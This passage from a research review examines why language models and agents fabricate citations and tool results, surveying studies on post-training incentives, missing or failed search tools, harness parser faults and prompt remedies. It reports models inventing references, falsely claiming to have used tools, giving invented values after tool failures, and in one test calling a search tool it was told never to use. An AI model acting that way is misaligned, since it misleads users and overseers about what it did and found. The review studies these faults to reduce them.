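The result is some evidence that training could teach the model to hold back, because its activations contain information correlated with fabrication. However, the probe used activations from the words of the finished citation, so it may have picked up patterns in the wording, such as blander titles, that a classifier could find in the text alone. Naboulsi does not claim that the model knows a reference is fake. The experiment also used a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter model, because the 70-billion-parameter version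 he had planned to study did not fit on his hardware.

### Would a careless evaluator reward the fakes?

The incentive account works only if whatever scores the answers in training favours those with fake references. To test whether this was plausible, Naboulsi built a deliberately naive scorer that used only four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, whether they followed a standard format, whether the authors looked plausible, and whether the venues looked plausible. It did not check whether the sources existed. Naboulsi trained the scorer on Tülu answers, then used it to compare answers from the OLMo-2 base model with answers from the final release. It rated the final release higher 85.8% of the time.

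Almost all of this preference (85.8%) came from post-trained models citing more. When Naboulsi compared only pairs with equal numbers of citations, the scorer preferred the final release 51.6% of the time, and 856 of the 904 pairs were ties. So the realistic look of the fabricated citations contributed very little.

The experiment shows that a scorer that rewards citations without checking them would give higher scores to the model that fabricates more, but it doesn't establish that the people who trained Tülu or OLMo-2 used such a scorer.

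### How far to trust the numbers

These rates depend on an imperfect way of detecting fakes. Naboulsi extracted 40,840 citations from the answers and looked them up in databases. He checked a sample of 50 by hand, and the look-up alone agreed with him on 46% of them. He therefore had a language model with web search judge every citation that the look-up had failed to confirm. The two methods together agreed with him on 96% of the sample, but 88% of the sample was real, so calling every citation real would have done nearly as well.

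On a harder sample of 150 citations, with many more fakes, the process caught 78% of the fakes, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fake. The look-up had also wrongly confirmed 8 of 20 citations, so Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 6,852 that the look-up had accepted. The judge rejected 27% of them.

This correction greatly changes the main result. With it, 73.7% of post-trained models' answers contained a fake citation when the prompt asked for citations, compared with 57.2% without it. Asking for citations raised the rate by 39.5 percentage points with the correction and 25.5 without it.

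The judge also became stricter partway through the project, labelling 37% of the first 16,500 citations fake and about half of the rest, although the mix of models and questions had hardly changed. Naboulsi could not establish why, but he found no sign that the shift affected some training stages more than others. He supplied all the human labels himself, and nobody else checked them. The direction of the effects is therefore much more reliable than any single percentage.

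### Reward or obedience?

Naboulsi considers whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself, and answers "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions. A model that has learned to do this, and has no way to look anything up, will produce two citations when asked for two. The results from the prompt about uncertainty fit this explanation well, since the models cited less when told that they could.

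Training is a cause on either explanation, because post-training teaches a model to follow instructions. It is unclear whether training ever favoured fabricated references themselves, or only favoured citing and obeying, with fabrication as a by-product. The evidence so far leans towards a by-product. The rise in fabrication begins with imitation training, occurs for every kind of question, and in two of the three model families consists almost entirely of more frequent citing.

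Researchers could test whether the reward causes fabrication by training two copies of the same model, rewarding one for any citation and the other only for citations that a look-up confirms, and then asking both for obscure references. If the second copy fabricated much less although both had the same knowledge, the reward would be the cause.

Naboulsi's models had no tools, so the study provides no direct evidence about agents that can search. They also had only 8 to 72 billion parameters. He had planned to include closed commercial models but did not run them in the main study, so the results may not hold for the most capable systems.

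### Newer models cite more

Larger and more recent models show a similar pattern. In *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected 14,056 research-level mathematics problems, most of them unsolved, and gave 90 of them to eight open-weights models without internet access. The models were four pairs, each a 2025 model and its 2026 successor from the same company. A language model picked out everything that looked like a reference in the models' reasoning, and an agent with web search checked whether each source existed.

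| Older and newer model | References per problem | Judged fake per problem | Share judged fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10.2% → 20.1% |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5.3% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B → Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 21.5% → 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22.2% → 14.7% |

Every newer model mentioned more references, and more fake ones, than its predecessor. But the share of references that were fake rose in two pairs, stayed level in one and fell in another. Across all four pairs, it fell slightly, from about 19% to 17%. As with Naboulsi's models, the number of fakes grew mainly because the newer models cited more. They also recalled far more real literature. For each problem, DeepSeek V4-Pro produced about 46 references that the checker did not judge fake, compared with about 4 for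 R1.

These figures count mentions in the models' reasoning, so a model that mentions the same invented paper several times may add several invented references to the total. A newer model that writes longer reasoning would also mention more references, even if its tendency to cite were no stronger. Many of the invented references may never reach the final answer.

Son and colleagues conjecture that the extra citing comes from training with search tools. Companies now often train models in a harness that can search and cite, and reward them for basing claims on what they retrieve. A model trained this way may learn to include papers and web addresses as a normal part of an authoritative answer. When run without the tools, it still includes them, but invents the references it would otherwise have looked up.

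If this is right, fabricated citations come from a mismatch between the weights and the architecture, because a model that learned to cite with a search tool would keep citing without one and invent the references. But Son and colleagues point out that their study can't separate the effect of search training from other differences between model generations, such as size, training data and the rest of the training recipe. Testing each model with search on and off would show whether the fabrications disappear when the tool returns, but not whether search training caused them. Answering that would require training otherwise identical models with and without a search tool.

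The conjecture also has to explain why the models mention sources much more often on some problems than on others. On research-level problems, about 65% of the models' traces contained at least one word from a fixed list that included "paper", "journal" and "arxiv", compared with 10% on AIME, a competition for school students. A trace could be counted without naming a particular source. Any model that has learned how mathematicians write would probably show some of this difference, even without search training.

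The prompt also affected how often fake citations appeared. Son and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking 500 of their problems twice, once with a prompt that told it to attempt the problem itself and point out any steps it could not resolve. With that prompt, the share of responses containing fake citations fell from 38% to 7%, according to another language model that labelled them. The share that made no real attempt fell from 22% to zero. The researchers also read 100 other responses by hand and found that 21 only listed related work and declared the problem open. It seems likely that the model produced some of the fake citations in place of an attempt.

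Training could also pass on fake references directly if the example answers contain them. In an early run, Son and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on responses before removing the fakes and non-attempts. The model hallucinated and scored close to zero on nearly every benchmark, and they suspect that the bad examples contributed. A run that failed so completely is weak evidence about citations, but training on fakes could also help explain why fabrication in Naboulsi's models jumped at the imitation stage.

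### Reasoning training and invented tools

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, varied the training themselves, but they measured invented tools, not invented citations. They assembled 296 requests that each require a particular tool, such as asking for the current time in a named village, and withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both tests is to say that the request can't be met. A typical failure is to make up a clock function and report the time it supposedly returned.

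Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks and tested it at regular intervals on requests with no tools and requests with an irrelevant tool. As it got better at the tasks, it failed more often on both kinds of request. The original model failed on 34.8% of requests with no tools and 54.7% of those with an irrelevant tool. ReCall-7B, a model trained with the same method, failed on 90.2% and 100%.

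To test whether the model had just learned to use tools at every opportunity, Yin and colleagues trained the original model on school mathematics problems that involved no tools. The failure rates still rose. Yin and colleagues conclude that strengthening a model's reasoning is itself a cause of invented tools.

Another possible explanation follows from Kalai and colleagues' argument. Every one of those mathematics problems has an answer, so the model was never rewarded for saying that it could not help. Such training might discourage the model from abstaining, whether or not it improved reasoning. A comparison run that included some unsolvable problems and rewarded the model for recognising them would help to distinguish the two explanations.

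Yin and colleagues' other evidence for the role of reasoning is mixed. They tested two Qwen3 models with step-by-step thinking switched off and on, which leaves the weights unchanged. With an irrelevant tool, thinking raised the smaller model's failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8%. With no tools, the rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% (12 failed requests to 16), which could easily be chance.

Their attempt at a remedy is more relevant to the incentive account. They trained ReCall-7B further on pairs of responses, marking an honest admission as better than an invented tool when the right tool was missing, and correct use of the tool as better than a refusal when it was present. Failures fell from 90.2% to 55.8% with no tools, and from 100% to 71.4% with an irrelevant tool. Instructing the model not to use tools that were not provided had barely reduced failures (to 87.5% and 98.9%). Changing what training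 favours can therefore change how often a model makes things up, although the model's score on ordinary tool-use tasks also dropped from 0.45 to 0.34.

These results apply only partly to citations. If an agent without a search tool pretends to search and reports results, any papers it lists are fabricated citations, and training that encourages pretend searches would produce more of them. But none of the 296 requests was designed to test references, and the irrelevant-tool test also counts misuse of a real tool, where the model may not have invented anything. A model can also write a fake reference from memory without pretending to use a tool.

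The closest evidence on citations themselves comes from Naboulsi's two Tülu families, whose last training stage added reinforcement learning. During that stage, the share of answers with a fake citation rose from 51.1% to 52.8% in the smaller model and stayed at 40.7% in the larger one. Either reinforcement learning affects invented tools and invented references differently, or the earlier stages had already caused most of the fabrication.

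## What happens when the search tool is missing or never runs?

Naboulsi's models had no search tool, so every reference came from memory. The same can happen with an agent if the designer doesn't give it a search tool, if the model has the tool but doesn't call it, or if the model writes a call that the harness never executes. In all three cases, the user sees an answer with references that no search produced.

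### Turning search off

The simplest way to measure the effect of a missing tool is to run the same model with and without it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) did this in *HalluHard* with two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 in thinking mode and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 100 research questions based on the abstracts of arXiv papers, some rarely cited and some famous. A second language model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and every question included an instruction to cite sources. An automatic judge took up to five claims from each answer, looked for the cited source, and checked whether it supported the claim.

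| Model | Search | Claims with a failed reference | Claims that failed the support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | Off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| | On | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| | On | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Without search, the two models' rates of failed references are 10.5 percentage points apart, and with search the gap almost disappears. If the variance is divided as in the earlier two-by-two example, search accounts for about 93% of it, the choice of model for 4% and the interaction for 3%. Both were leading models when they came out, though, and including a much weaker one would probably have increased the share due to the choice of model.

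Failed references include more than fabricated citations. The judge passes a reference only if the work exists and its details are correct, so a real paper listed with the wrong authors could fail. The rates are also per claim, so one invented paper cited for three claims can count three times. In a check on about 120 claims, the judge disagreed with human annotators on 3% of the references. An error of that size matters little for a rate of 28% but a good deal for one of 6%, so the large fall is more certain than the exact rate that remains. Some of the remaining failures may also come from answers where the model had search but did not use it, since Fan and colleagues left the search settings at their defaults.

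Search helped less with legal questions. For GPT-5.2, the share of legal claims with either kind of failure was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, while for Opus 4.5 it fell from 44.8% to 33.0%. Because these figures combine both kinds of failure, search could have reduced invented cases without lowering the total if more claims failed the support check.

Fan and colleagues also gave models short questions about individual papers, some real but little cited and some invented. The models abstained more often when the paper was invented, possibly because a real but obscure paper leaves some trace in the training data, which makes a guess more likely to succeed. Naboulsi found the opposite pattern in older, smaller models, which produced more fake references when asked about works that did not exist. The difference could also be due to his questions, which allowed longer answers. In Fan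 and colleagues' tests, models abstained far more often on short questions than in long answers.

Earlier models did much worse from memory. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports on a study of OpenScholar, a system that draws on 45 million scientific papers, in which other language models fabricated 78–98% of the titles they cited. But OpenScholar has its own model as well as its own retrieval, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search.

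### Factual errors are a different measure

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also compares models with browsing on and off, partly because many developers use the models without browsing, but it measures factual errors rather than citation errors. The prompts ask for detailed answers about concepts and objects (the two LongFact sets) or for biographies of notable people (FActScore). OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong.

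| Test set | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on | GPT-5 thinking, browsing off | GPT-5 thinking, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact-Objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Here the model matters more than the tool. On all three test sets, OpenAI measured a lower error rate for GPT-5 thinking without browsing than for o3 with browsing. Browsing made the most difference to o3's biographies, where it removed about three quarters of the errors.

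These rates are weak evidence about fabricated citations. A model can get every fact in a biography right and still link to a page that never existed, or get a birth year wrong without citing anything. A better model may also have learned more about notable people without learning the exact titles of obscure papers. This could partly explain why search mattered more than the model in Fan and colleagues' reference test but less than the model in OpenAI's factual test. The two studies also compared different pairs of models.

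### Claiming to have used a missing tool

A model without a tool can also report a result as if it had used one, as Yin and colleagues found with their invented tools. *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which Qwen3 32B was asked for Apple's current share price without being given any tools. In its reasoning, the model wrote that a tool called "get_stock_price" was available, and its answer gave a price of $193.67. A Llama 4 model given the same prompt replied that it had no access to live prices.

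The post concludes that the Llama models passed this test and Qwen3 failed, but one of the two Llama 4 models falsely claimed to have used a tool at the same rate as Qwen3 (16.7%). With only 6 to 14 trials per condition, that rate could reflect only one or two answers. The test shows that the behaviour occurs, but not which models are more prone to it.

The same post reports that Qwen3 sometimes called a search tool despite an instruction in the system prompt never to use it. Such an instruction may not be enough, so a designer who wants an agent to work without search should remove the tool.

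### The model has a tool but does not call it

Amani and colleagues found that models differ in how readily they search, even with the same instructions, but some of their prompts may not have needed a search. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) contains 750 questions that do need a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The simulated tools return values chosen to differ from what a model is likely to remember, so an answer from memory will usually be wrong. Another 250 questions need no tool and serve as controls. Within each field, every model had the same system prompt and tools, and could choose whether to call a tool.

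All 19 models in the main comparison sometimes failed to make a tool call when they needed one. The failure rate ranged from 11.8% for Grok-4.3 to 28.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5.4-Mini at 14.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 15.6%. All the models used the same harness, so their differences come from their weights or from how well each model suited that harness. Even the lowest rate was nearly 12%, which may have more to do with the test than with the models, because some of its questions may look answerable from memory.

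Models that call tools more freely do not necessarily miss fewer of the calls they need. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on 98.4% of the control questions, which it should have answered directly, yet had no valid call on 20.6% of the questions that required one. The definition of a skip may explain this. Soni counts a skip whenever the record of the run contains no valid executed call, so a run whose only call was in a format the harness did not recognise would count as one.

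The skip rate also doesn't show whether the model admitted that it lacked the information or made up a value. Two small models that Soni left out of the main comparison, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no valid calls on any question that required one. In several cases, their answers still attributed plausible values to a named tool. Soni suspects that the program that reads the model's output may have missed some of mistral-7b's calls.

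A designer can avoid skipped searches by making the harness run a search before every answer. This would waste time on questions like Soni's controls, and it would not help if the harness failed to recognise the model's calls.

### The model writes a call that never runs

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, traced a similar fault to a rule in the harness. He ran 13 models, none newer than 2025, with simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. In this harness, the model writes each tool call as ordinary text on a line beginning with "Action:" and its answer on a line beginning with "Final Answer:".

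Each tool call normally runs before the model continues, but two features of the harness can prevent this. First, the harness sets no stop sequence (text that makes the model stop generating), so the model can write an action and go straight on to an answer. Second, if an output contains both, the parser, the part of the harness that reads the model's output, accepts the answer and ignores the action.

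Here is an invented example of a run that goes wrong:

1. The harness sends the model a question about the temperature in London, with a list of weather tools and the format for calling them.
2. The model writes an action line that calls the weather tool for London.
3. Nothing stops the model at this point, so it continues with "Final Answer: It is 14°C and cloudy in London."
4. The parser finds the final answer and ends the run without executing the action.
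5. The user receives a temperature that no tool returned.

With a search tool, the same fault could produce a fabricated citation. The model might write a search query for dosing errors among night-shift nurses, then cite the invented 2021 paper by Lindqvist and Moreau without waiting for results.

Gurram counts a run as fabricated tool use if no tool returned anything but the answer still reports a result or claims to have completed an action. His rates come from runs in which the harness was set to alter one detail of the first tool call, to test the effect of a wrong argument. That alteration cannot have caused these fabrications, because runs without an executed call had nothing to alter.

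A simple rule-based classifier found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. These are lower bounds, since the classifier caught only 66–73% of the cases that a language model judge flagged. The judge's labels are provisional because Gurram has not yet compared them with human labels. The table uses both measures for nine of the 13 models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with no tool call | Judged fabricated, of runs with no call | Fabricated, all runs (judge) | Fabricated, all runs (rule) |
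|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 63% | 77% | 48.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 95% | 69% | 65.5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 39% | 67% | 26.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 60% | 24% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 15% | 93% | 14.0% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 14% | 86% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 1% | 1 of 2 runs | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 0.5% | 0 of 1 run | 0% | 0% |
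| GPT-4o | 50 | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini have nearly the same overall rate on the judge's measure. GPT-4o-mini made no tool call in 60% of its runs and fabricated a result in about a quarter of those. GPT-4.1-mini made no call in 15% of its runs but fabricated a result in nearly all of those. A harness that made sure every call ran would help with the missing calls, while training a model to abstain would help with fabrication when no call is made.

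### Why the cause is both the parser and the model

The nine commercial models had 469 runs without a tool call. In 462 of these, the model wrote an action and a final answer in the same output. The parser rule was therefore part of the cause in nearly every case, because a harness that ran the action first would have given the model a real result or an error message.

But the parser cannot be the whole cause, because some models rarely or never triggered the fault in the same harness. GPT-4o made a tool call in all 50 of its runs, GPT-4.1-nano in 198 of 200 and Qwen2.5-7B in 199 of 200. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-7B did better than both the 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Perhaps training taught some models to stop after writing an action in this format and others to keep writing, but Gurram did not test this.

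The same model can also behave very differently in another harness. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, where the model provider's interface handles tool calls separately from answer text. The harness can then run the tool before asking for an answer. If the model still fabricated in two thirds of the runs without a call, its overall fabrication rate would fall from 26% to about 4%. This is a rough projection, because Gurram gives no fabrication rate for native function calling.

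The comparison also changes more than the parser. Native function calling normally gives the model the exact parameters each tool accepts, but Gurram's prompts left these out, so models often had to guess parameter names, such as "duration" where the tool expected "duration_minutes". When he reran GPT-4o-mini with the parameters included, its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Some of Qwen2.5-14B's improvement may likewise have come from the extra information or a more familiar format.

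Gurram suggests either adding a stop sequence after each action or rejecting a final answer that follows an unexecuted action. Either would be a smaller change to the harness and a cleaner test. He does not report fabrication rates with either change, so the size of the parser's effect is still unknown.

### Finding the fault in the logs

This fault is easy to miss when looking only at the final answers. On ordinary runs with no altered arguments, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% on a crude check for words from a reference text in the answer. The reference texts described the tasks but did not contain the correct values, so an answer that named the right city could pass with an invented temperature. The same runs scored 5.6% on Gurram's stricter check, which compared the answer with the tools called and the values they should have returned.

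Gemini-2.0-Flash executed so few calls that the wrong arguments the harness inserted had almost nothing to affect. The missing calls also made the model look resistant to errors. In an earlier version of the analysis, it seemed to reject 95% of the wrong arguments.

Similarly, a reference checker might show that a cited paper doesn't exist, but not whether the model skipped the search or wrote a search that the harness ignored. To tell these cases apart, a designer needs a log of both what the model wrote and what the harness executed.

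### Real tools instead of simulated ones

All of Gurram's main results come from simulated tools, none of which returned papers or web pages, so they do not measure fabricated citations. He also ran a small pilot in which four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search. These tasks differed from those in the main study and ranged from question answering to coding and data analysis.

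The pilot counted a run as fabricated if the model made no successful tool call but gave a confident answer. By this measure, 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real tools were fabricated. Models made a tool call in 84.7% of runs in both conditions. The definition may include correct answers that the model worked out without a tool.

Gurram treats the two conditions as equivalent because the difference is reliably smaller than 10 percentage points, a limit he set in advance. That limit is wide for a rate of about 14%, but the confidence interval is narrower, from 5.6 points lower with real tools to 1.2 points higher. GPT-4.1 was an exception, as its rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools. In 23 of the 33 pairs of runs with different outcomes, the model called a tool in one run but not the other. It made that choice before any tool ran, so the difference probably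 reflects chance variation between runs more than whether the tools were real.

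## What happens when the tool runs but returns nothing usable?

Even when the harness executes a search, the result may be useless. The agent can then tell the user that the search failed, search again, or answer anyway. If the user asked for sources, an agent that answers anyway may invent them.

In a signalled failure, the tool returns an error, such as a timeout message. In an unsignalled failure, the tool marks the call as successful but returns an empty, damaged or irrelevant result, so the model has to detect the problem from the content.

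Web requests often fail without signalling an error. A server sends a status code with each page, and code 200 means the request succeeded. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched 4,795 addresses cited in a dataset of expert-checked answers, using a simple program that does not run a page's scripts. About 52% returned code 200, but according to automatic labels, 23% of those lacked the page's main content. Some were empty page frames, and others were tests to block bots. Another 26% of the addresses returned an explicit error code refusing access. The program received the content of only about 40% of the pages. An agent with a full browser may do better. However, four document and scholarly hosts, including Springer and MDPI, accounted for two thirds of the bot tests and block pages returned with code 200, so agents that look for papers may be especially likely to encounter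 this problem.

### A test in which the tool always fails

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as banking, stock control and flight status. Each question asks for an exact value that the model can get only from a tool. The test harness requires a tool call on the first turn, allows more on the next two, and blocks them after that. Every call returns the same unusable data, so retrying cannot help.

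For example, a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns this:

`{"status":"ok","data":{"value":#Zx!!}}`

Sethi and colleagues would classify the possible replies as follows:

| Reply | Classification |
|---|---|
| The service returned an unreadable value, so I can't give you the balance. | Honest report |
| I am not able to access account balances. | Unfaithful refusal, because the tool exists for that purpose |
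| The balance appears to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted. | Hedged |
| The current balance is $4,182.30. | Fabrication (invented value) |
| The current balance is #Zx!!. | Fabrication (repeated payload) |

They call a reply dishonest if it is a fabrication or an unfaithful refusal, without implying intent. Hedged replies almost never occurred (one in 5,111).

Sethi and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and used a larger Gemini model to classify the replies. They based their main results on the 688 questions that fell within the tool's described purpose, because on the others a reply that attributed the failure to the tool's limits would have been accurate.

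With a deployment prompt, which told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1% of replies were dishonest. With a neutral prompt that left out this instruction, the rate was 10.2%. It varied far more with the type of failure:

| What the tool returned | Marked as | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "redacted" placeholder instead of the value | Success | 30.2% | 45.3% |
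| A corrupted value | Success | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | Success | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | Success | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| An empty result | Success | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | Success | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 1.2% | 0% |
| A timeout | Error | 1.2% | 0% |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the rate depends almost entirely on whether the tool signals the failure. This is probably too strong, because the payloads differ in more than their status. A redacted payload contains a string where the value should be, and a timeout message doesn't. To isolate the signal, an experiment would have to send the same payload twice, marked once as a success and once as an error. In the closest comparison here, 7 of 86 replies were dishonest after an empty result and none of 172 were after an error message. So the signal seems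 to matter, but much of the 45.3% may come from the model having a string to copy.

Redacted and corrupted values account for 59 of the 97 dishonest replies under the deployment prompt. In those cases the model may have repeated the damaged string or invented a value, and the fabrication label covers both. A customer who reads that their balance is "redacted" will probably realise something went wrong, but one who reads an invented balance of $4,182.30 is much less likely to.

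The overall rate of 14.1% also depends on the test's equal mix of eight failure types. An agent whose tools nearly always fail with a timeout would have a rate close to zero.

Evidence from real scientific databases gives some support for the role of signals. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 unsignalled failures in 15 database tools. Most of these failures began in the database's interface or in the code connecting it to the agent. They observed, without giving rates, that the agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often did not say when results had been cut short.

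### Other models and prompts

Sethi and colleagues repeated part of the test with three more models. Compared with the neutral prompt, the deployment prompt raised fabrication by 17.5 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 6.2 in gpt-oss-120b and 15.3 in gpt-oss-20b. An instruction meant to keep a model faithful to its tools can therefore increase fabrication when a tool fails. Stricter wording does not always make the problem worse, though, since a stricter version of the instruction slightly lowered the main model's dishonest rate, to 12.1%. The results reported for the three extra models compare prompts rather than types of failure, so they do not show whether signals matter as much for other models.

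They also read the default system prompts of nine agent frameworks, the software packages developers use to build agents. None included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. Under the default prompt of one framework, smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest replies 12.1% of the time. The rate was 24.7% under CrewAI's prompt and 13.4% under LlamaIndex's, but these two rates are not directly comparable with the others because they come from a different protocol, in which the model answered once from a prepared transcript and the questions were not limited to the 688. CrewAI's prompt had the most firmly worded requirement for a final answer, which may explain its high rate.

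### Requiring a status line

The most effective remedy was a short addition to the system prompt that told the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before its answer, and listed the situations that count as a failure. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% (97 replies) to 0.87% (6 replies). Telling the model to verify the data, without naming an alternative to answering, worked less well. The rate was 6.5% when Sethi and colleagues added this instruction to the deployment prompt and 4.5% when they replaced the instruction to rely on the tool with it.

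They think the status line works because it gives the model something it is allowed to write instead of an answer. This would fit Naboulsi's finding that models without tools invent far fewer references when the prompt says uncertainty is acceptable. But the instruction also lists nearly every type of failure in the benchmark, including redacted placeholders and unreadable text, and this list may account for part of the improvement. An experiment could test this by keeping the list and dropping the status line.

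The addition was less effective with the frameworks' prompts:

| Default prompt | Without status line | With status line |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (half of the domains) | 28.3% | 6.1% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| smolagents | 12.1% | 5.8% |

A harness can also read the status line and block an answer marked FAILED, or run the search again. At least 99.7% of replies marked FAILED were honest. When the model left the line out, 46–49% of replies were fabricated, so a harness should treat a missing line as a warning. The remedy's effect on usable results is unknown, because every payload in the benchmark was unusable. A model with this instruction might sometimes report a failure when the tool had worked.

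### Some models are dishonest even after an error

Sethi and colleagues break down their results by type of failure for four prompts. Under each of these prompts, at most 1.2% of replies after error messages were dishonest, but all of those replies came from one model. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI reports a test in which agents had to answer questions with broken browsing tools. It classified 61% of o3's responses and 11% of GPT-5 thinking's as deceptive. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 thinking on tasks in which tools were disabled or returned error codes, and had rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish.

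Some models are dishonest even after a clear error, and training probably helps. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from this training. OpenAI's definition of deception is also broader, because it includes false claims about what the model did.

### When "nothing found" is false

It can be hard to define an honest reply to an empty result. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, sent empty or damaged payloads, all marked as successes, to two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3 models, and classified 56.6% of their replies as fabrications. But the paper counted a reply as a fabrication if it presented "no transactions found" as a verified result. By that standard, an agent that says it found no papers would be fabricating, although users would usually want it to say this. The 56.6% is therefore a poor measure of how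 often these models make up content.

A tool can report "nothing found" even when matching records exist. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial data services that return zero results when a query contains a term they don't recognise. A people-search service returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", and marked both calls as successes.

They gave such services to twelve models and examined 94 runs that ended with zero results. The agent tried another term in only 11 of these runs, and none of those attempts succeeded. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that there were no such records, and in 12% it invented a figure. One model produced eight of the roughly 11 invented figures, so the tendency to invent seems to vary greatly between models.

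The architecture caused the empty results. For one search field, the tool's description gave only one example of an accepted term, and the models chose an unrecognised term in all 88 attempts. When Li and colleagues listed every accepted term in the tool's machine-readable specification, the models chose an unrecognised term in none of 89 attempts. Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services, though this result doesn't obviously favour the company.

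### A search engine that refuses

A search engine usually can't detect when its results are useless, and it returns its best matches even when none of them answers the question. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested what happens if the tool refuses to return results instead.

The experiment ran each of 557 questions twice, once with a complete index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and once with a reduced one. The reduced index left out every passage from the articles that held the answer, along with any other passage containing it, so the agent could answer correctly only from memory. The agent could search up to eight times and had no advance warning that the tool might refuse.

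For questions whose answers were not in the index, the researchers varied only what the tool returned. Three of the seven agents (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5) responded strongly to these changes. The table shows the average abstention rate for these three.

| What the tool returned | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
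| An empty list | 79.4% |
| The code NULL_RESULT | 79.5% |
| The code, plus an explanation that the index may lack the information | 83.7% |
| The code and explanation, plus advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

An empty list worked as well as an explicit error code. When the tool returned irrelevant passages, 65% of the wrong answers across the agents contained words copied from them. A warning had little effect while the passages were still there. Together with the results for redacted and corrupted values, this suggests that models are most likely to go wrong when the tool returns something they can copy.

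The other agents hardly changed. This table compares irrelevant passages with a refusal that includes the explanation, and averages results across the two sets of questions. It leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Chandradevan and colleagues tested less fully. Some runs ended without an answer, so the percentages do not add up to 100%.

| Agent | Abstained | Wrong answer | Right from memory | Searches per question |
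|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% → 94% | 82% → 5% | 4% → 1% | 1.3 → 2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% → 100% | 62% → 0% | 5% → 0% | 1.1 → 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% → 57% | 50% → 26% | 12% → 11% | 5.2 → 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% → 3% | 41% → 40% | 32% → 33% | 3.2 → 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% → 4% | 51% → 47% | 41% → 45% | 2.8 → 2.7 |
| Search-R1 | 0% → 1% | 96% → 94% | 4% → 5% | 3.2 → 4.9 |

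The refusal had a less consistent effect on searching than on abstention. On questions that require linking two articles, the explanation raised Qwen3-8B's average number of searches from 1.4 to 4.1. Adding the advice brought it back down to 1.7, perhaps because the advice told the model that "unknown" was acceptable.

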